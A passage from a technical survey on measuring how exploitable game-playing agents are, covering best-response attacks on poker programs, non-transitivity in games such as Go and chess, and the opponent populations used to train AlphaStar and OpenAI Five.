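| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
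| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper beat the least exploitable program by 3 milliblinds a hand but was more than twice as exploitable. A strong professional aims to win at least 50 milliblinds a hand. Polaris, the University of Alberta's program, won a 2008 match against human professionals, although each of its five strategies could lose between 227 and 264 milliblinds a hand to the best possible counter-strategy. Johanson and colleagues think any opponent would be unlikely to win that much without knowing the program's whole strategy in advance, which a human player does not know.

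Earlier work on a toy poker game had shown that a finer abstraction could produce a more exploitable strategy. Johanson and colleagues found little sign of this in limit hold'em, where larger abstractions consistently gave less exploitable strategies. But they found that a program could overfit to its abstraction. As CFR ran longer, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, while in the full game it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly for the rest of the run.

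One of the Polaris strategies gives further evidence that an exact equilibrium of the simplified game is not the safest strategy for the real one. Its makers trained it as if every win paid 7% extra, to make it more aggressive against weak players. In the real game it was exploitable for 227 milliblinds, compared with 235 for the equilibrium of the same simplified game. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may have hidden some of the errors caused by simplifying the game, but they call the result surprising and do not settle on an explanation.

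### Local best response

Exact measurement helped researchers make rapid progress in limit hold'em, and by 2015 the program Cepheus had essentially solved the game after more than 900 processor-years of computing. The no-limit version used in the competition has over 10^160 decision points, against 10^14 for limit, so an exact best response is out of the question. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a cheap substitute called local best response. It is an opponent that knows the agent's policy but looks only one move ahead:

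1. At the start of a hand, give equal probability to every pair of cards the agent could hold.
2. After each of the agent's moves, multiply the probability of each pair by the probability that the agent would make that move with it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. For each possible bet, work out how often the agent would fold, and how often its remaining hands would lose if nobody bet again.
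4. Make the move with the highest expected winnings, or fold if every other move loses money.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the local best response program has a 40% chance of winning a showdown. Checking (passing without a bet) is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. If the program bets 10, the agent folds 60% of the time, but the program's chance of winning against the hands the agent keeps drops to 25%. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 chips, so the program bluffs.

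Lisý and Bowling tested the programs that finished second and third in the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1, and two older entries from the University of Alberta. The makers of the winner, Baby Tartanian8, could not support the test in time. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program built for the experiment, which distinguished every hand but had only two bet sizes, the pot and all its chips. The table shows how many milliblinds per hand the local best response won under different limits on its own betting. In the last two columns, it only checked or called until the third betting round.

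| Program | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | Pot or all-in, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| All hands distinguished | −424 | 1,607 | −536 | 2,403 |

Every competition program lost more than 3,000 milliblinds a hand to the best version of the attack. A player who folded every hand would have lost only 750. Yet Slumbot had lost only 12 a hand to Baby Tartanian8, and the margin in every match among the top three programs was less than 24.

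Most of the losses came from grouping hands together. The attack won thousands using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs' simplified games almost always included, so misread bet sizes could not explain those losses. The program that distinguished every hand avoided this problem but still misread unfamiliar bet sizes. A few such bets, including the minimum and two, four or eight times the pot, were enough for the attack to win 1,849 a hand from it.

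The local best response is a legal poker strategy, so on average it cannot win more than a true best response. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, but the bound can be very loose, so a loss by the local best response does not show that a program is safe. Against the program that distinguished every hand, the local best response lost 536 milliblinds a hand when limited to the bet sizes in that program's model of the game. An exact calculation under the same betting limits showed that a true best response would have won 90 milliblinds a hand.

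The attack's main weakness is that it bets as soon as a bet looks profitable, even when waiting for more cards would make a later bet worth more. Making it wait until the third round therefore raised its winnings against Slumbot from 763 to 3,763.

### Learning the best response

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker rule of thumb with a neural network so that the method could work in other games. Their attacker also has access to the agent's policy and uses it to calculate which hidden cards the agent is likely to hold. It then searches ahead, drawing the agent's replies from that policy instead of assuming the agent plays well. The network learns from the results which moves to examine and how to evaluate the positions they lead to, much as AlphaZero's does.

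In small games where the best response could be computed exactly, the attacker usually won at least 95% of what that response would. Against a no-limit player who ignores the cards and either calls or raises at random, it won 47.9 big blinds a hand, compared with 24.4 for the older local best response. But against a reconstruction of Slumbot it won only 1,259 milliblinds a hand, less than a third of what Lisý and Bowling had won from the original with a hand-tuned attack.

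In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of their AlphaZero replica, which differed in how the network learned to predict the winner. With 800 visits a move, one version won about 77% of its games against the other. But a trained attacker won roughly 40% of its games against that stronger version and only 20% against the weaker one, so choosing the version with the better head-to-head record would have meant choosing the one that lost more often to the attacker.

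These win rates rose when the researchers trained the attacker in stages, first against AlphaZero with one visit, then with 10, 50 and so on up to 800. Timbers and colleagues report that the attacker then had a win rate of "around 90%". Wang and colleagues, citing the training curves in the same paper, give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits, which they estimate played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

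Changing only the attacker's training raised AlphaZero's measured weakness from at most 40% to 65%. If the researchers had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the agent was much safer. More training or a different attacker might raise the figure again, and an attack of this kind can't rule that out.

Policies that are almost equally exploitable can also differ in how much training an attacker needs to exploit them. In Leduc poker, always folding has an exploitability of 1 and a strategy from seven iterations of a CFR variant has an exploitability of 1.01, but the attacker found the reply to always folding much sooner.

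### How Libratus repaired its gaps

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built before Pluribus, dealt with its weaknesses partly by tracking where opponents looked for them. It started with a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of no-limit hold'em. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* explains that the blueprint came from a variant of CFR that samples parts of the game tree, because going through the whole tree even a moderate number of times was impossible.

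From the third betting round on, Libratus recalculated its strategy for the rest of the hand in much finer detail, using the exact amount the opponent had bet. In earlier rounds, it had to rely on the blueprint and round bet sizes missing from it to ones it included. Each night during the 2017 match, another part of the program picked early-round bet sizes that the human opponents used often and the blueprint handled poorly, calculated an equilibrium strategy for them and added it to the blueprint.

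The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. Libratus beat four professionals who specialised in the two-player game by 147 milliblinds a hand, about three times what a strong professional aims for. The professionals discussed its weaknesses with each other throughout, so this was a harder test than ordinary play. But the result is still an average against four people, so it sets no upper limit on what a best response could have won. The nightly repairs covered only bets that somebody had tried.

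### Safe play and exploitative play

Libratus used its opponents' bets to repair weaknesses in its own strategy and did not try to exploit their mistakes. An agent that does try to exploit mistakes gives up some safety, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Always playing paper wins 0.3 a game against the earlier player who favours rock. If an agent plays paper in a fraction p of games and the equilibrium policy in the rest, it wins an average of 0.3p a game from this player. But it also becomes exploitable for p a game, which is what it would lose on average to an opponent who always plays scissors. This possible loss is more than three times the gain.

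Accepting a larger worst-case loss can be worthwhile when the opponents are weak and do not adapt. PULPO, exploitable for 399 milliblinds, won the 2010 competition's bankroll event, which rewarded total winnings against all the entrants. It always made the same move in a given situation, and its design traded a larger worst-case loss for higher winnings against weak programs.

An agent can also start from equilibrium and depart from it as evidence accumulates. The program in Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* first assumes that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy computed in advance. It adjusts this model as it observes how often the opponent makes each move, and it continually recalculates a best response to the model. The starting assumption lets the program profit after a small number of hands, but its best response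 can perform poorly if the model is inaccurate.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses a neural network to model its opponents. It extends AlphaHoldem, a 2022 poker agent that learns by playing its own best earlier versions and plays each hand without information about previous ones. AlphaExploitem also receives a record of all previous hands against the same opponent. In training it plays against strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of older versions, and hand-made weak players, some too aggressive and others too cautious.

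In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem won about 1.0 big blind a hand from the weak players, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained in the AlphaHoldem style. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller three-card game, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. Hiding the record of past hands roughly halved AlphaExploitem's winnings, so much of the gain came from adapting to the opponent. In Leduc, it did about as well against weak players it had not trained against as against those it had.

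Murgoci and colleagues also report that AlphaExploitem loses nothing against equilibrium opponents. That is weak evidence of safety, because an equilibrium player can fail to exploit most of an agent's weakness, as in the earlier Leduc experiment. A harder test would be an opponent that plays badly for a hundred hands while the agent adapts, then switches to whatever beats the adaptation. The hand-made weak players cannot do this, since each follows a fixed policy.

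## 2019 to 2021: the structure of games in which strength is not transitive

A single ranking of runners predicts nearly every race, because the faster runner usually wins, but a ranking is no use for predicting results in rock-paper-scissors. Chess, Go and StarCraft II lie between these extremes. The more closely a game resembles rock-paper-scissors, the less beating one opponent shows that an agent has improved against the others. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind found a way to separate the part of a game that a ranking explains from the part it doesn't, then proposed that the games people enjoy all have roughly the same structure.

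### Ratings and what they leave over

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues treat each trained agent as a single move in a larger game, as PSRO does in its payoff table. The function φ(v, w) gives the average score of agent v against agent w, for example v's probability of winning minus one half. The game is zero-sum and gives both players the same options, so φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). Chess and Go fit this description if each pair of agents plays twice, swapping colours.

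A game is transitive, in their sense, if every agent has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

A game is cyclic if every agent's scores average zero over all opponents, so that its wins against some agents balance its losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game, and their proof shows how to calculate both. An agent's rating is its average score against all agents:

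f(v) = average of φ(v, w) over all w.

The cyclic part is whatever the ratings fail to explain:

c(v, w) = φ(v, w) − [f(v) − f(w)].

The function c is cyclic because its average over all w is zero. The average of φ(v, w) is f(v), which cancels the −f(v) and leaves the average rating of all the agents. This average is zero because whatever one agent wins, another loses.

Suppose player A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.1. Each row of the table gives one player's scores, and the player's rating is the average of that row, including the zero it scores against itself.

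| Player | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |

Subtracting the rating differences from the scores leaves the cyclic part.

| Pairing | Score | Rating difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| B against C | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| C against A | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

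The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each win is worth 0.3. Between A and C, this exceeds the rating difference of 0.2, so the top-rated player loses to the bottom-rated one by 0.1.

Ratings are also a poor guide to which policies are worth keeping. The equilibrium mixture in this game is four ninths A, four ninths C and one ninth B, so C, the lowest-rated policy, appears as often as A, the highest-rated. Someone who discarded C because of its rating would be left with A and B, conclude that A was unbeatable, and play it every time.

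Adding a copy of an existing player can change the order of the ratings. If a second copy of C joins, A's average falls to 0.05 and B's rises to 0.1, so B takes the top rating although nobody has changed how they play. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the same weakness in Elo ratings, which cloned agents can distort. The equilibrium mixture does not have this problem, because the two copies of C share the four-ninths probability that C had alone.

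The decomposition can produce a cyclic part even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of its games against each opponent, and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. The players can be ranked 1, 2, 3, with each one beating everyone below it. But player 2 has the best average score, so both Elo and the averages above put it ahead of player 1, even though player 1 beats it. The decomposition then adds a cyclic part of 0.15 to make up the difference. The paper proposes describing each player by two numbers instead of one, and reports better predictions than Elo's on results from several real games, including chess and StarCraft II.

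### What self-play takes for granted

In a transitive game, the choice of training opponent makes no difference in principle. The best reply to any opponent is the agent with the highest rating, so an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them by the same amount.

In practice, playing a much weaker opponent gives an agent almost no information about which changes would help. Under Elo's model, the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the rating difference. It flattens out when one side is far stronger, so once an agent wins nearly every game, changes to its play barely affect its win rate. Self-play solves this by giving the agent an opponent of its own strength, and Balduzzi and colleagues think it is well suited to games that follow Elo's model.

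But self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats the previous one also beats all earlier ones. They illustrate how this fails with the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc around the origin. If v has coordinates (v₁, v₂) and w has coordinates (w₁, w₂), the score is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Each agent is a point on a disc, and agent v beats agent w if w lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from v. Every agent away from the centre therefore beats half the disc and loses to the other half, and its scores average zero. Three agents at the same distance from the centre, a third of a turn apart, form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. The agent at the centre ties with everyone and is the equilibrium. If the disc has radius 1, any other agent's exploitability equals its distance from the centre.

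Suppose self-play starts with an agent on the rim, and each new version lies 40 degrees clockwise from the last. Versions 2 to 5 each beat every earlier version. Version 6 also beats versions 2 to 5, but it loses to version 1. Every version has an exploitability of 1, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle.

A researcher who stopped after version 5 would have a payoff table that fits a ranking perfectly, even though the full game is entirely cyclic. Bertrand and colleagues prove that in a slight variant of the disc game, a group of players contains no cycles unless the players surround the centre. The first five versions cover only 160 degrees, so they do not surround it.

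Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this can happen in any game. An agent that seems worse than the others may belong to a cycle whose remaining members nobody has found yet, just as rock looks useless to someone who has seen only rock and paper. They write that, without further assumptions about the game, results within a finite population do not support strong conclusions about the whole game.

They also compared training methods in two highly cyclic games. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The final agent from self-play did worse than populations trained with PSRO against either equal or equilibrium mixtures, while the paper's own variant, rectified Nash response, did best. When the researchers instead evaluated all the agents from self-play as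 a population, self-play slightly outperformed both standard mixtures in Blotto but still came last in the other game. Some of self-play's disadvantage in Blotto therefore came from discarding the earlier agents.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer a further assumption of the kind that Balduzzi and colleagues found missing. They argue that games people enjoy reward practice and allow many styles of play. Experienced players therefore usually beat beginners, but players of similar skill can have lopsided results against one another, as when one chess opening works well against some replies and badly against others.

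"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" (2020) predicts that style matters less as players improve, because fewer ways of playing remain competitive. It also predicts that there are few ways to play so badly that you lose to everyone. If height represents skill and width represents the number of policies at that level that beat one another in cycles, the game looks like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

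A simplified version of the hypothesis divides all the deterministic policies in a game into layers. Every policy in a layer beats every policy in the layers below it, so cycles can occur only within a layer. The number of policies per layer increases from the top layer down to the largest one, then decreases. Any finite game fits this definition if all its policies go into one layer, so the definition is informative only when there are many layers.

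Real games are not this tidy, and Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser grouping called Nash clustering to measure them:

1. Find an equilibrium mixture over all the policies. The policies that it plays with positive probability form the first cluster.
2. Remove them and find an equilibrium mixture over the rest. The policies in this mixture form the next cluster.
3. Repeat until no policies remain.

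In the three-player example, A, B and C all belong to the first cluster, and a player D who lost to all three would be the only member of the second. In a game with a strict ranking, every cluster has one member. If a game has several equilibria, the researchers use the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. They prove that each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later cluster, but an individual member may lose to a policy from a later cluster. The size of a cluster measures the amount of non-transitivity at its level.

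### Nine games, most of them small

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for this shape in nine games. Eight were board games: tic-tac-toe, a reversed version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on both 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The ninth was StarCraft II.

For each board game, the researchers created 2,000 players from standard tree-search programs. They varied the search depth to get different skill levels and the random seed to get different behaviour at each level, and they included programs that tried to lose. Every pair played twice, once with each side moving first. After removing players with identical results, they had about 1,000 left in a typical game. For StarCraft II, they used the results of 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game.

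All nine games had the expected shape, with the largest clusters at middling strength, but several other games did not. The disc game has no ranking, and in Colonel Blotto the clusters kept growing as strength increased, because an unexploitable player has to randomize over every rearrangement of the same division of coins. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, resembled Blotto. This is a reason not to apply the hypothesis to poker, where strong play has to be unpredictable.

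The evidence for full-sized games is thinner than a count of nine games implies. Go, for example, was played on a 3×3 board, which has nine points, while a full board has 361. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling does not cover the possible strategies evenly, and it may have made the top look narrower than it is. In a small game, a program that searches to the end plays the same way whatever its random seed, so many of the strongest players would have been duplicates. The StarCraft II agents came from a process that trained later agents to beat earlier ones, and the researchers say that the result describes AlphaStar's population, not necessarily the game.

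The paper's random model suggests another reason for caution. It assigns each player a random strength from a bell curve, then adds random noise to the result of each pairing. This game also has its largest clusters at middling strength, mainly because most of the players are there. A bulge there may therefore reflect how many players the researchers sampled at each level.

### A cycle of 2^1000 strategies in Go

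For full-sized Go, Czarnecki and colleagues have a proof instead of a sample. They show that the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 deterministic strategies, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. It works as follows:

1. Divide the board into two halves of 180 points each, leaving the centre empty. Black plays only on one half and White only on the other, so nobody captures anything.
2. Give every strategy a number. A player announces its number through the order in which it fills its 180 points. There are 180! possible orders, which is more than 2^1000.
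3. After 360 moves, each player knows both numbers. Both look up the pairing in a table that they share, and the player that the table marks as the loser resigns.

The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses. If every strategy beats all lower-numbered ones, except that the last loses to the first, the strategies form a cycle.

The same argument works in any game where players can exchange information before the result is settled. In tic-tac-toe, it shows that 47 strategies can have any desired pattern of results against one another. In ten minutes of StarCraft II or Dota 2, players could exchange at least 36,000 bits by making tiny movements, which allows a cycle of 2^36,000 strategies.

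No sensible player would use such strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the wide middle of the spinning top. The proof therefore shows that enormous cycles exist, but not that trained agents run into them. For tic-tac-toe, they also calculated the bound when both players search a fixed number of moves ahead. It fell rapidly as the search got deeper, which supports the idea that the top narrows as play improves, without relying on a sample of players.

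### How large a population would have to be

Using the layers, we can state precisely when training against a population must succeed. Suppose a learner stores a fixed number of policies. At each step, it finds a new policy that beats all of them and replaces one of them with the new policy.

A new policy that beats every stored policy cannot come from a layer below the best of them, because it would lose to that one. If the population contains a whole layer, the new policy must come from a higher layer, because a policy from the same layer would have to beat itself. For example, suppose one layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, and the layer above it has a single policy that beats all three. A learner that stores only one policy can cycle within the lower layer forever, but a learner that has stored all three must move up to find a policy that beats them all.

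Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training converges if the population is at least as large as the highest layer it has reached, provided that this layer is above the widest one. If the whole population is still below the widest layer, it must be at least as large as that layer. For games without neat layers, they prove that if the population includes a complete Nash cluster, any policy that beats every member of the population belongs to a stronger cluster.

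Applying the guarantee requires knowing how large the layers are. Czarnecki and colleagues say there is no simple way to find out without going through the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. Listing the policies is infeasible even in tic-tac-toe, which has about 10^567 deterministic strategies that behave differently.

In Go, the required population is too large to build. All strategies in a cycle must be in the same layer, because otherwise a strategy in a lower layer would beat one in a higher layer. If Go has layers of this kind, its widest layer therefore contains at least 2^1000 strategies, and a population that starts below that layer would need at least that many members.

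The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a much smaller population may still make progress. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on their sampled games with a deliberately poor learner. It started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size that varied by game, training reached the strongest players in almost every experiment. No population was large enough in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in a game that followed Elo's model.

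"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" (2020) concludes that an agent with a better starting point needs fewer opponents. Tree search or imitation of human games starts the agent high up in the spinning top, where the layers are supposed to be small. This would explain why simple self-play worked so well in Go, while StarCraft II needed a large population. If the top is narrow, a weak player should also have little chance of beating a superhuman one, which researchers could test. A program from 2022 beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. These results form a cycle that runs from the top of the game to well below it.

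### Human chess games

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, which first appeared in 2021, looked for the spinning top in games between people. They collected over one billion games from the online chess servers Lichess and FICS. They drew a sample from these games, sorted it into bins and built a payoff table from the results between bins. They then measured non-transitivity at each level of skill by Nash clustering and by counting rock-paper-scissors cycles of length three.

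They report that the strategies people use in chess do have a spinning-top shape. When they ran fictitious play with a population of limited size on their data, training needed a fairly large population to converge, and the minimum size depended on how non-transitive the strategies were. They also found that human players have more difficulty improving at ratings where non-transitivity is high, but they did not have the records of individual players over time that would make this finding more convincing.

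Where two bins had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the result that the Elo formula predicts. They mention that the formula for Glicko-2, the rating system Lichess uses, would have been more accurate, but a larger problem is that Elo's formula always favours the higher-rated player. Online servers mostly match people of similar strength, so the missing pairings were probably those between strong and weak players. If some weak style of play beat strong players, the filled-in results would have hidden that they were exploitable.

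*JiangJun* (2023), which presents a program for xiangqi (Chinese chess), repeated the analysis with just over 10,000 human games from an online platform. It also found the largest Nash clusters at intermediate ratings. Both datasets contain only games between people, who had no reason to search for bizarre moves that might defeat one particular program.

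## 2019 to 2023: population training in StarCraft II and Dota 2

No population can cover every strategy in a game as large as StarCraft II, so it matters which opponents an agent trains against. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained with almost 900 stored opponents, many of which came from agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, trained without such agents and mostly played against itself. Both programs beat professional players. In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against OpenAI Five for four days, and one team won ten games in a row.

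### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. They play in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step.

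Trial and error alone is unlikely to find good strategies among so many actions. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, so it will probably give up on aircraft long before it learns to use them well. Vinyals and colleagues therefore started every agent from a network trained to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During later training, agents were penalized when their move probabilities differed from this network's. The main agents also received extra reward in some games for building the same things in the same order as a randomly chosen human player.

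The researchers then trained twelve agents at the same time, four for each race. Now and then, an agent added a frozen copy of itself to a shared pool called the league. The agents were of three types:

| Type | Trains against | Adds a copy to the league | Restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | Current main agents (35% of games), all stored players (50%), old main agents it can no longer beat and old main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
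| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, or older versions of them while it is still too weak | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter (6) | All stored players | When it beats every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a quarter of copies |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind later entered in matches against people. A main exploiter only has to beat them, so it can rely on a trick that any well-prepared opponent would stop. For example, if the main agents neglect their defences against aircraft, a main exploiter may discover this and, once it wins often enough, leave a copy of itself in the league. The main agents then keep playing the copy until they learn to shoot aircraft down. Meanwhile, the exploiter has restarted from the imitation network and may find a different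 weakness. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat.

The league resembles PSRO, except that its agents all learn at once and each type has its own mixture of opponents.

### Matchmaking by win rate

A main agent late in training beats many of the stored players nearly every time, so choosing opponents evenly would waste most of its games. AlphaStar's matchmaking instead depends on x(B), the agent's current probability of beating stored player B. The agent meets B with probability

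f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)), summed over all stored players C.

The usual choice for f is (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength, because an agent learns little from losing every game. For a hypothetical league of four players, with p = 2, the two formulas give these shares of games:

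| Agent's chance of winning | Even choice | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

Weighting opponents by (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against each one, matters most when a single stored player has found an exploit. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 players and loses 95% against one exploiter. Its average win rate is 94.1%, and fixing the weakness completely would add less than one percentage point. If the agent trained against an even mixture, it would meet the exploiter in only 1% of games, and those losses would have little effect on its training. With the weighting, it meets the exploiter in 78% of games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the formula as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result, whereas fictitious play maximises the average.

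### What each part of the league contributed

To test the parts separately, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on one map, with Protoss against Protoss. They first trained main agents without exploiters and varied only the choice of opponents. The table shows each method's Elo rating against a fixed set of test opponents and its win rate against its hardest past version, averaged over training.

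| Training opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play was rated almost as high as the combination and far higher than fictitious play. But it won less than half its games against its hardest earlier version, so it could no longer reliably beat strategies it had once defeated. Adding past versions as opponents fixed most of this without lowering average strength.

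Exploiters made a larger difference to the ratings. Adding main exploiters to the combined method raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the formula in the paper, the full gap of 284 points corresponds to winning about 67% of games. As a measure of exploitability, Vinyals and colleagues also had whole leagues play their equilibrium mixtures against each other. The league scored 6% with main agents only, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both types of exploiter.

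These tests probably favour the full league somewhat. Forty of the test opponents were early main agents and league exploiters from full league training, so they resembled the opponents the full league had practised against. The others followed strategies the researchers chose by hand, such as attacking early with flying units. DeepMind trained every opponent with its own methods, and none had trained specifically against the agents under test.

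The results within the league fit the spinning-top account, in which strong players seldom form cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted a rock-paper-scissors cycle only when each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. The equilibrium mixture of the league gave most of its weight to recent players, which also suggests that the main agents were not cycling through strategies.

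### AlphaStar against people

In 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online matchmaking system. Each of the final main agents played 30 games. The Protoss agent won 25 and reached a rating of 6,275, the Terran agent won 18 and reached 6,048, and the Zerg agent won 18 and reached 5,835. These ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

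DeepMind tried to make the games fair. AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map as people do, could take at most 22 actions in five seconds and reacted with a delay. It played on four maps. Its opponents had agreed to possibly play against it, but it used anonymous accounts, and the matchmaking system chose who played whom.

AlphaStar lost 29 of the 90 games, and DeepMind published the replays. An agent rated near the top of the ladder will lose some games to other top players, so these losses aren't evidence of an exploit. Finding an exploit usually takes repeated games against the same agent, and AlphaStar played on anonymous accounts so that people wouldn't recognise it. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of testing because AlphaStar had lost its anonymity after 50 games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated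 play.

In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against the professionals Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, five against each. That version did not have to use the camera and could act more often than the final one, and TLO was not playing his usual race. A prototype that did use the camera then lost a follow-up game to MaNa. One game is not enough to tell whether he had found a repeatable way to win, and the prototype was not the agent that later played on Battle.net.

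### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, and each team also has small computer-controlled units called creeps, which march in groups towards the enemy base throughout the game.

OpenAI had already seen an apparently unbeatable Dota 2 agent lose. *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a bot for the one-against-one version of the game that beat Sumail, a top player in that format, 6–0. He called it unbeatable. At a public event during the same tournament, people played over 1,000 games against the bot and found three kinds of exploit. In one, the player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps away until dozens were chasing the player around the map, and the bot's defensive tower eventually fell. Earlier that week, a professional had beaten the bot by buying an item that it had never faced so early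 in a game. OpenAI then added that early purchase to the bot's training.

OpenAI Five played the full game of Dota 2, with a copy of the same network controlling each of its five heroes. According to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. Playing past versions was meant to keep it from forgetting how to counter strategies that its latest version no longer used.

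OpenAI also favoured opponents that could still win. Each stored version i had a score q(i), and the agent met it with a probability p(i) proportional to e^q(i). Every ten iterations, the current agent joined the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If the agent lost to version i, the score stayed the same. If it won, the score fell:

q(i) ← q(i) − 0.01 / (N · p(i)),

where N is the number of stored versions. Dividing by p(i) compensates for meeting some versions more often than others, so two versions that the agent beats equally often lose points at the same average rate. Versions that always lose gradually drop out of training.

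Berner and colleagues relied on random variation, not exploiters, to expose the agent to unfamiliar situations. In training games they varied the heroes on each team, their starting strength and the items they bought. They noticed that all five heroes tended to stay together and fight whoever approached, which won fights but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. To change this, they also assigned heroes to different parts of the map and penalised them for leaving, though a later experiment suggested that this made little difference.

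The preference for group fights also affected early matches against people. In August 2018, OpenAI Five won three games against strong teams, each in less than 25 minutes, and lost five, each in more than 35. Berner and colleagues explain that early versions won quickly if they gained an advantage but could not recover if opponents avoided fights and got ahead. OpenAI (2018) reported that one of the losses came after a live audience deliberately chose bad heroes for the program.

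After eight more months of training, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. The match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded a few items. By then the program had learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind.

### Four days of public games

Five days later, OpenAI opened the program to the public. OpenAI (2019) had announced that the event would test how far OpenAI Five was exploitable "or can otherwise be reliably beaten". Berner and colleagues report that it played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215 (99.4%) and lost 42, to 29 teams.

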